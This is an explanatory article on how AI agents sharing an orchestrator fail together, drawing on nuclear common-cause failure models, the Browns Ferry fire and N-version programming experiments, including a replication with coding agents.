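# Correlated failure among AI agents that share an orchestrator

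## What an orchestrator is and when failures are correlated

A multi-agent system is software in which several language models work on one task and exchange results. Each model is an *agent*, meaning that it runs in a loop, calls tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and picks its next step from what the tools return. In a common design, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called *workers*, and then assembles or checks their results. Companies use this design because workers can run at the same time and the orchestrator doesn't have to process each worker's long trail of searches. But every worker depends on the orchestrator's decisions, so one bad decision may spoil all of their work. Engineers have studied this kind of dependence in nuclear plants for decades, but most measurements of it in language-model agents date from 2025 and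 2026.

Suppose a customer asks for a report on home batteries in Australia. The orchestrator splits the job into prices, safety, manufacturers, regulation and recycling, and writes a short assignment for each. Five workers search the web and draft a chapter each. The orchestrator reads the drafts, perhaps sends one back, and merges them. Anthropic's Claude Research feature works similarly. Its lead agent analyses the request, chooses a strategy and starts several search agents in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes systems in which one agent (a planner) divides the work and another assigns it. The pair can count as one orchestrator here.

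### Who sends messages to whom

A system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of pairs of agents that can communicate, which makes different arrangements easy to tell apart.

In a **hierarchical** topology (also "centralized" or "star"), each link connects the orchestrator to one worker, so five workers need five links. The worker on prices sees the chapter on regulation only if the orchestrator passes it on. In a **peer** topology ("decentralized" or "mesh"), no agent is in charge and any agent can write to any other, so five agents have ten links. In Kim and colleagues' version, the peers debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. Hybrid topologies have an orchestrator and some direct links between workers.

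In a **voting** topology, all the agents answer the same question separately instead of dividing the job, and a fixed rule, usually the majority, picks the answer. Agents that each write a different chapter, for example, have nothing to vote on. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that voting can correct individual errors, but that agents who can see each other's votes may simply conform.

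In the simplest case, a final step concatenates what the agents wrote without voting or comparing, so an invented battery price goes straight into the report. Kim and colleagues call this kind of system "independent". The term describes how the agents are connected, and it can mislead because agents with no connections between them can still fail on the same occasions.

Commercial products offer more than one of these. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, "subagents" report to a main agent, while the members of an "agent team" share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly. Anthropic also offers workflows in which the plan is written in an ordinary script, so a group of agents can follow one plan without an orchestrating agent.

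### Common cause, cascade and chance

Failures are *correlated* when agents fail together more often than they would if they failed independently at the same individual rates. If each of the five workers independently writes a bad chapter 5% of the time, about 2.3% of reports will have two or more bad chapters. We would therefore expect about 23 such cases in 1,000 reports, and a count of 60 would need an explanation.

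One explanation is a *common cause*. The orchestrator misreads "Australia" as "Austria" and puts the wrong country into every assignment. The customer gets five competent chapters about the wrong market, though no worker influenced another. Another explanation is a *cascade*. The worker on prices misplaces a decimal point, a second worker uses the figure to calculate how soon a battery pays for itself, and the orchestrator bases its summary on the result.

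Reliability engineers make the same distinction. *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, by Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, defines a common-cause failure as two or more faults that share a cause and occur at the same time or nearly so. A cascade starts with the failure of one component and spreads as a chain reaction. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a cascade in a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the production schedule, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their own jobs correctly, but they rely on the wrong figure.

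Cascades and failures from a shared cause need different remedies. A check on the messages between agents can stop a cascade, since the error has to travel through a message. It doesn't help when five agents misread the same chart in the same way without communicating. The remedy then is to make the agents less alike or remove the shared cause.

An orchestrator's bad plan fits both categories. The workers share a common cause of failure, while the system as a whole suffers a cascade that starts at the orchestrator and reaches every worker in one step. Each description suggests a repair: checking the plan before it goes out, or having someone other than its recipients question it afterwards.

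*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. "Austria" in the assignments is an error. If the orchestrator notices it before the report goes out, there is no failure.

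### What the agents share

Agents under one orchestrator can have a good deal in common, and most of it does not require an orchestrator.

| What they share | How one fault reaches several agents | Does it need an orchestrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A wrong division of the job sends every worker down the wrong path | Usually, though a script can hold the plan |
| Instructions | Every assignment names the wrong country | No; a common instruction file does the same |
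| Base model | Every agent misreads the same kind of chart | No |
| Tools | The search tool returns outdated pages to everyone | No |
| Context | A false figure in a common document enters every prompt | No |
| Provider | An outage or a content filter blocks every call | No |

How much context the workers share depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It receives its own standing instructions, the assignment that the orchestrator writes, the project's instruction file and a set of tool definitions. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation or tool results, so if the orchestrator omits a fact from the assignment, the worker does not have it. A "fork" instead copies the whole conversation so far, including anything false in it. Other frameworks share documents more widely. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes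 a pattern in which, after any agent edits a document, the orchestrator puts the complete new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. This keeps the agents consistent, but it also spreads false edits to all of them.

Of the things agents can share, the base model is the easiest to confuse with the orchestrator as a cause of correlated failure. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that miss the same new scheme because the model misclassifies a particular turn of phrase. The system then reports high confidence because all five agree. Five peers or five voters running on that model would have the same blind spot without an orchestrator, and agents on different models may share part of it because their training data overlaps. An orchestrator can also direct workers that run on different models, and Anthropic's software has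 a setting for this on each subagent. An experiment in which agents under an orchestrator fail together therefore shows little about orchestration unless the experimenters also run the same agents without one.

A failure caused by dependence on a model provider can be mistaken for an agent's error. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had ended the orchestrator's run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed one of the other agents in most of these cases.

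### The same average, a different kind of day

Suppose a company runs 100 jobs a day and each fails with probability 0.05, independently of the rest. The mean number of failures is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.2. Most days have between two and eight failures. About one day in 170 has none, and about one in 87 has more than ten.

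Now suppose one coordinator handles all 100 jobs. On one day in twenty it is faulty and ruins every job, and on the other nineteen days nothing fails. The mean is still 5 failures a day, but the variance is now 100² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475, so the standard deviation is about 21.8. You could not tell the two companies apart from their yearly failure rates alone.

One formula covers both. With *n* jobs, failure probability *p* and correlation ρ between any two jobs,

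$$\text{variance} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

Setting ρ = 0 gives the first company and ρ = 1 the second. Because the formula multiplies ρ by *n* − 1, even a modest correlation greatly increases the spread when there are many jobs. Suppose the coordinator makes every job fail on one day in a hundred. On the remaining days the jobs fail independently at about 4%, which keeps the mean at 5. The coordinator now causes only a fifth of all failures, a share reliability engineers call the beta factor, and ρ is about 0.19. The standard deviation is still about 9.7, more than four times what it would be if the jobs failed independently.

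Whether this is bad depends on what the jobs are for. A team that can redo ten failed jobs a day can almost always keep up in the first company, but on one day in twenty in the second, it has more failures than it can redo. Suppose five agents answer the same question as backups for one another, and each is wrong 5% of the time. All five are wrong together about once in 3.2 million questions if their errors are independent, and once in 20 if their errors are perfectly correlated.

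But when every part of the work is necessary, correlation helps. The battery report needs all five chapters. If each chapter fails 5% of the time, 77% of reports will be complete when failures are independent, and 95% when the chapters only fail together. Wang and colleagues note more generally that dependence can make the chance of getting every step right much higher or much lower than it would be under independence. A system with correlated failures is therefore not necessarily unreliable, and its average failure rate and the concentration of its failures need separate measurements.

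Counting where faults entered is a third measurement, and the other two can't be inferred from it. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes a substantial majority of failures in four kinds of multi-agent system to the orchestrator, and only 32.4% to individual workers. This does not show that separate jobs fail together. If each job starts its own orchestrator and each orchestrator makes its own mistakes, a thousand jobs can suffer hundreds of unrelated orchestrator failures, even though the workers within each affected job go wrong together. For a whole day's jobs to fail at once, the fault has to outlast a single job, as a bad line in a shared instruction file or a faulty model update would.

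### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect an orchestrator to be a single point of failure, and Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, list this as a potential drawback of central control. This is partly because everything passes through one agent. Workers are also poorly placed to notice the orchestrator's mistakes. Reid and colleagues observe that workers generally cannot see the full task, so a worker given a sensible-looking assignment about Austria has no grounds to object. The orchestrator also has the harder job because it must keep track of the whole plan over a long run, and *Recognize Your Orchestrator* identifies this as the source of the weakness.

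The same structure also supports the opposite expectation, because an agent that everything passes through can check everything. Kim and colleagues call this a validation bottleneck, where a worker's error has to get past the orchestrator before it reaches the final result or any other worker. Among peers, the same error can go directly to four other agents, and in a system that only joins outputs, it can reach the customer without being checked.

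These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the checkpoint argument is about errors that begin with a worker and the single-point argument is about errors that begin with the orchestrator. Which matters more in practice depends on how often each kind occurs and how good the check is. There is some reason to doubt the quality of the check. Wang and colleagues note that verifiers often share the information of the worker they are checking, and in Anthropic's design the orchestrator receives only a subagent's final message. An orchestrator that reads a chapter on battery prices sees the worker's summary but not the web pages that would reveal the misplaced decimal point.

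## Common-cause failure of redundant equipment in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have several pumps for the same job because any one of them may fail to start when needed. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the pumps fail independently, two will fail together one time in 10,000 and three one time in a million. Real pumps fail together much more often than that. Engineers began to account for this in their calculations in the 1970s, and a fire that decade showed how one cause could affect both a safety system and its backup.

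### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were closing a hole they had opened in a wall to run new cables into the Unit 1 reactor building. The cables came from the cable spreading room, where the plant's control cables come together. The workers held a candle to their temporary seal to check for air leaks. The seal was highly combustible and caught fire, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975). Air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side of the wall, so the draft pulled the fire through the hole. The workers fought the flames they could see and apparently didn't realise that cables were burning on the other side.

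According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, the fire began at about 12:20, and about twenty minutes later the operators saw controls and instruments behaving oddly, especially those of the emergency cooling systems. They shut the reactor down at 12:51. Fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and has to stay under water, but at 12:54 the operators lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. Around 1 pm the valves on the main steam line closed, cutting off the steam that drove the feedwater pump, the remaining source of high-pressure cooling water. The fire had affected both of the plant's main systems for supplying high-pressure water in an emergency.

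The operators then opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for the condensate booster pumps, which are part of the plant's ordinary steam circuit, to push water in. At about 6 pm the relief valves lost their air supply and closed, and the pressure rose too high for the booster pumps to supply water. Only the small pumps that serve the control rods were still working until the operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 pm. As the operators lowered the pressure, the water level dropped from its normal 5.08 metres above the fuel, but it never fell below 1.22 metres.

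Equipment intended for other purposes kept the fuel covered after the emergency systems failed. Those systems had little wrong with them mechanically. The fire had burned the power and control cables of safety systems and their backups, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016). Multiplying the pumps' failure rates would not have accounted for this damage. Regulators published guidance on separating electrical systems only in February 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), but Browns Ferry's construction permit dated from 1966.

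### The beta-factor model

One fire shows that a shared cause can defeat a backup, but it doesn't show how much to allow for such causes in a calculation. In the mid-1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to do it. Let *Q* be the probability that a pump is unavailable when operators need it. Fleming divided *Q* into two parts, one for causes that affect only that pump and one for causes that disable all the duplicates at once. The beta factor, β, is the second part as a share of the whole:

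$$Q = Q_{\text{own}} + Q_{\text{common}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{Q_{\text{common}}}{Q}.$$

It follows that the common part is β*Q* and the pump's own part is (1 − β)*Q*. A group of *m* pumps fails completely if the common cause occurs, or if every pump happens to fail for a reason of its own. When these probabilities are small, we can simply add them:

$$P_m \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^m.$$

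If *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, then with three pumps the first term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 0.0095³, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

| Number of pumps | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

If only one pump failure in twenty has a shared cause, losing all three pumps is about 500 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. Adding a second pump still greatly reduces the risk of losing them all. A third reduces it by a further 15% or so, and a fourth by about 0.2%, because the probability of a shared-cause failure, β*Q*, doesn't depend on the number of pumps. Halving β would cut the risk to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which adding pumps could not do. For failures this rare, β is also nearly equal to the correlation ρ between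 failures of two pumps, which is about 0.05 here.

In the model, a common cause always disables every pump. This is a weakness because, in practice, a bad batch of bearings might be in only two of three pumps.

### Alpha factors and the failure records

The later alpha-factor model allows for partial failures of this kind. For a group of *m* components, analysts count the failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to *m*. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define the alpha factor for *k* components as

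$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m},$$

where *n*ₖ is the number of events that disabled exactly *k* of them. A group of three therefore has three alpha factors, which add up to 1.

The Idaho National Laboratory estimates these factors for the US regulator from reports by commercial plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events for motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, and some events are ambiguous. If three pumps deteriorate together without quite failing, the analysts may score the event as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. They also rescale the counts because plants have groups of redundant components of different sizes.

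For a group of three pumps, the four events end up as 1.125 triple failures and 0.68 double failures, against about 217 single ones. To steady the estimate, the analysts add a starting assumption (a *prior*) drawn from many kinds of equipment. It carries the weight of about 59 more events, of which 0.28 are triple failures. The estimate is then

$$\alpha_3 = \frac{1.125 + 0.277}{218.5 + 59.1} \approx 0.005.$$

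The 90% interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.013, a factor of about 25. The same tables give a "Beta" of 0.0106 for three pumps, but it includes failures shared with only one other pump. The figure comparable to Fleming's β is 0.005, a tenth of the value in the worked example.

With the measured factors, and each pump still unavailable 1% of the time, the probability of losing all three pumps in that example is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, still some 50 times the figure for independent pumps. With four pumps, the probability of losing all four is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the fourth pump cuts the risk by more than half, whereas the beta-factor model showed almost no benefit from adding it. I would not rely heavily on this improvement, because both figures come from the same four events and a rule for rescaling them.

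Some equipment is far more prone to shared failure. The highest factors in Ma and Kvarfordt's tables belong to travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions block a screen in a group of three, the chance that all three are blocked is about 6%, twelve times the figure for pumps. The factor also varies with the cause of the failure. For a pair of pumps, Ma and colleagues give 0.0107 overall, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as heat or debris. An engineer who knows why the first pump failed can therefore better estimate the chance that the second will fail too. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the common-cause probability in its risk model when an inspection finds a deficiency that could have affected all the duplicates.

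Common-cause events of all types fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Analysts therefore have fewer events to count, which Ma and colleagues call one of the biggest problems for future estimates. They now prefer priors specific to each type of component, which lower most pump estimates by 10–70%, and they planned a 2026 update with data from 2011 to 2025.

The database leaves out failures that originate outside the component, so it doesn't count a pump that fails to run because it has lost power. Analysts include that dependence explicitly in their model of the plant, and Ma and colleagues recommend the same for a digital controller whose failure affects several components. The 0.005 for pumps therefore covers only the common-cause failures that remain after engineers have accounted for the shared equipment they can see on a diagram.

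An orchestrator is visible shared equipment, so by this reasoning a model of the system should include a separate failure probability for it. The beta factor would then cover less visible things the workers share, such as a base model's blind spots.

### Root cause, coupling factor and defence

Engineers analyse a common-cause failure by identifying its *root cause*, which is the reason a component failed, and its *coupling factor*, which is whatever let the same cause reach the others. If a technician misreads a manual and sets a valve wrongly, the misreading is the root cause, and it disables one valve. If the same technician sets all three valves, the shared technician is the coupling factor. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was a flame next to a combustible seal, and the coupling factor was that the fire could reach the cables of both a system and its backup.

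A *defence* can remove the root cause or break the coupling. Separation puts distance or a barrier between duplicates. Diversity uses different designs or manufacturers, although independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. Staggered testing checks the duplicates at different times. If a crew tests all three pumps together every three months, a fault that has disabled all of them goes unnoticed for six weeks on average. Testing one pump each month takes the same effort and reduces the average to about two weeks, if the crew checks the other pumps as soon as it finds a fault.

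In the US records for 1997–2020, design was both the most common cause of common-cause failures and the most common coupling factor. Analysts most often identified a change to the maintenance programme as the defence. Diversity came fourth, also behind changes to how equipment connects and behind better monitoring.

The same analysis works for the five workers on the battery report. For each of the six things they share, the analyst asks what could go wrong with it, how the fault would reach several workers, and what would block that route or expose the fault early.

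| Shared element | Possible root cause | Coupling factor | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The orchestrator overlooks that the customer asked about homes without solar panels | All five assignments come from one plan | An agent with the customer's original request checks the plan before work starts |
| Instructions | Someone adds a wrong unit conversion to the instruction file | Every worker loads that file | One worker gets the new file first, and the others wait for a check of its output |
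| Base model | The model misreads a certain kind of chart | The same model reads every chart | A different model reads the important charts again |
| Tools | The search index stops updating | All searches go to one index | A scheduled search with a known, recent answer; a second index |
| Context | A shared document contains a false price | The document enters every prompt | Each figure carries its source, and workers open the source before using it |
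| Provider | An outage or content filter stops the calls | All calls go to one provider | A standby provider, and software that reports an unfinished job as unfinished |

Each defence protects against only some shared failures. Buying the same model through a second provider helps during an outage, but the model still has the chart-reading fault. Putting a different model from the same provider on one worker helps with that fault but not during an outage. Workers kept separate also can't detect contradictions between chapters, because they can't see the chapters the others write.

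Retrying is a poor defence for the plan, though it is tempting for all six rows. In a sample of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to a point before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Checking against evidence looks more promising. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements, with one instance assessing each run, and rated its confidence as medium for more than half of them.

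### Pumps and agents

The shortage of failure records is probably the smaller part of the problem in applying these methods to agents, even though pumps have decades of records and agents don't. If a company produces 1,400 battery reports, each with five workers writing one chapter apiece, and 5% of the chapters are bad, it will have 350 bad chapters to study. US plants recorded about that many failures of pumps to start in fifteen years.

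The larger difficulty is that the agents will change while the company is still counting failures. Even for plant equipment, the estimated chance that a failure disables both members of a pair fell from 0.04 on data from 1991–2005 to 0.02 on data from 1997–2015, and analysts have repeatedly dropped older records as the rates declined. A company may change its agents' model, prompts or tools every month, so a beta factor estimated in March might no longer apply in June. The list of coupling factors would probably need only small corrections.

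Agents also influence each other, which the beta-factor model does not account for. It treats any failure outside the common cause as independent, so an additional pump can only help. But a new agent may introduce an error that four others then adopt, so the risk can rise with the size of the group. The model therefore suits agents that work without contact better than peers in a debate. Even for those agents, it gives only the chance that *all* of them fail, which is of little use when each agent writes one chapter of a report and every chapter is needed.

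Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. A pump starts or it doesn't, while two careful readers may disagree about whether a chapter on recycling is bad. If the same model grades all the chapters, the flaws it consistently misses will distort the count of shared failures.

It is unclear whether anyone has estimated a beta factor for agents. One can't be calculated from Wang and colleagues' records, which identify the earliest fault in each failed run but not how many workers failed from the same cause. Some papers on groups of language models report a different quantity, also called β, which is the share of all questions on which every model is wrong. For the three pumps in the worked example, the equivalent share would be 0.0005, while the beta factor is 0.05.

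To estimate a real value, a company would have to record the outcome for every worker on every job, including jobs that turned out well overall, and find the cause whenever several workers failed. Unlike a plant operator, it could also rerun the same thousand jobs with a different orchestrator, or with none, and compare the counts.

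## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Records like these, with an outcome for every worker on every job, exist for computer programs. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers wanted software to have the protection that a spare pump gives. Pumps wear out at different times, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so installing one doesn't help. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the case for spare hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software, where the faults are in the design.

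Researchers proposed *N-version programming* in 1978 to get around this. Several teams each write the whole program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The finished programs all run on every input, and a vote picks the output that most of them give. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. But three versions cost about three times as much as one, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method mostly interested people working on safety-critical systems.

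The teams have no orchestrator and exchange no messages, but they share a specification and whatever they learned before they started. Their joint failures therefore show how much workers can fail together without anyone coordinating them.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program in Pascal. The program decides whether a missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. It reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results.

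The students tested their own programs, and each version then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Next, the researchers ran every version on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a version failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. If an unusual radar event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

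Most of the programs rarely failed. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed.

Some of that would happen by chance. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, and the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none of them fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

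$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1.$$

If the versions failed independently, *P*ₘₒᵣₑ would be about 126 in a million at the observed failure rates, but joint failures were ten times as common. The excess is 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

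Students at different universities wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, so having the same teachers doesn't fully explain the shared failures. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too. If the two versions had failed independently at their individual rates, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds.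 This mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

The same mistake can therefore produce mostly separate failures. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different mistakes that caused correlated failures, because some special inputs are difficult for several parts of the program. Counting how many workers made the same error therefore doesn't measure how often they failed together.

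The experiment could not detect errors in the specification. The reference program followed the same specification as the students' programs, so if the specification had stated a condition wrongly, all 28 programs could have agreed on the wrong answer and the researchers would have recorded no failure. The tenfold excess occurred even though someone had carefully corrected the instructions. Workers under an orchestrator face this kind of correlation too, and any wrong assignments add to it.

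### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought that the students had programmed too casually and tested inadequately, and that a strict process would have removed most of the faults. They said the problem was too small to allow diverse solutions, since the specification was six pages long and one student had solved it in 327 lines. They also cited their own UCLA study of six versions of a flight-control program, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical.

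Knight and Leveson answered the complaint about quality by pointing out that their 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. The UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which Knight and Leveson thought left its programmers less room to differ than a short specification covering only what the program must do.

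Joseph also argued that if three versions fail in three different ways, there is no majority, so the system doesn't give a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when someone needs one has also failed. Which side is right depends on the application. A railway system in Gothenburg ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, so it only needed to avoid identical errors. But a system with no such safe fallback needs a correct answer.

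The most convincing part of the reply is a replication by NASA and four universities. They produced 20 versions of another program, using a method close to the UCLA one and with Kelly on the team. They ran these versions on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. But all of these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson had limited their own conclusion to the one problem they tested.

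### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail on the same inputs. Suppose many programmers could write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the fraction whose versions fail on input *x*. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies.

Pick an input at random, and then pick a programmer at random. The chance that this version fails on *x* is θ(*x*), and averaging over all inputs gives the ordinary failure rate, E[θ]. Now pick a second programmer, with no connection to the first. Both versions face the same input, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging again gives

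$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The second equality is the definition of variance. Independence predicts a joint failure rate of E[θ]². Because a variance can't be negative, the actual rate is on average at least that high. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of all independently written versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 100 times as many. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%. The correlation ρ between the two versions is about 0.5. It doesn't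 require anything to break, unlike the shared-cause failures that the beta factor measures.

A vote is useless in this example. On a hard input, a majority of three versions fails with probability

$$3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3,$$

and when θ is 0.5, this is also 0.5. The group of three fails exactly as often as a single version, and so would a group of 101. If the hard inputs defeated 60% of programmers, voting would make matters worse, since a group of three would fail on 65% of them. If they defeated 10%, it would fail on only 2.8%. More versions help on inputs that defeat fewer than half the programmers and do harm on inputs that defeat more than half.

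Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case in which no more than 10% of programmers would write a version that fails on any given input. Five versions then fail about 100 times less often than one, but they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed these levels of difficulty because nobody had measured them.

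In the 1986 experiment, two versions picked at random from the 27 both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, so when one failed, the other also failed about 2% of the time. That is far below 50% but about 26 times the average failure rate. The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair may fail together much less often. Two versions with different faults may never fail together.

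### Using different methods on purpose

Teams that work separately may still approach the problem in the same way. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, credit Kelly with distinguishing between the "random" diversity that separate work produces and enforced diversity, in which the versions must use different algorithms or data structures.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover it. Let θ_A(*x*) be the fraction of programmers using method A who fail on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the fraction for method B. With one version from each, the same reasoning gives

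$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method in the example has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which half of the programs using it fail. If the two sets are the same, both versions fail on 0.0025 of inputs, as before. If the sets have nothing in common, the versions never fail together. They fail together as often as independent programs would if the sets share one in every 10,000 of all inputs, which is a hundredth of each set. The methods therefore need to have almost entirely different weaknesses, and changing the programming language won't achieve that if the difficulty is in the geometry.

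Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to allocate methods for certain systems that need only one of their versions to be right, but they found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote. This distinction matters for the experiments with language models because one of them used pairs in which only one version had to be right.

### Voting can still pay

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) cites Les Hatton's 1997 argument that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated. The 1986 data support this. A single version failed on an average of 702 inputs per million, while a majority vote among three failed on 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Correlation removed most of the predicted benefit, but voting still cut failures by a factor of 19. In the NASA experiment,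 voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 30, from 0.6% of inputs to 0.02%. In Kelly's earlier experiment, where the programs were much worse, voting only cut it from 27% to 20%.

Whether the gain justifies the cost depends on what else the money could buy. One alternative is a single good program, as in the title of Hatton's article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, but the two options are hard to compare. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with another use of the same effort. Six of their own 27 students wrote programs that never failed, so a buyer who could have identified one of those programs wouldn't have needed a vote.

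### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, which have made extra versions easy to produce. They used 23 models across five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the interceptor program from the original specification once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs in the 200 screening tests. The researchers ran the remaining 48 versions on a million random inputs.

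| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1.1 | about 0.3 |

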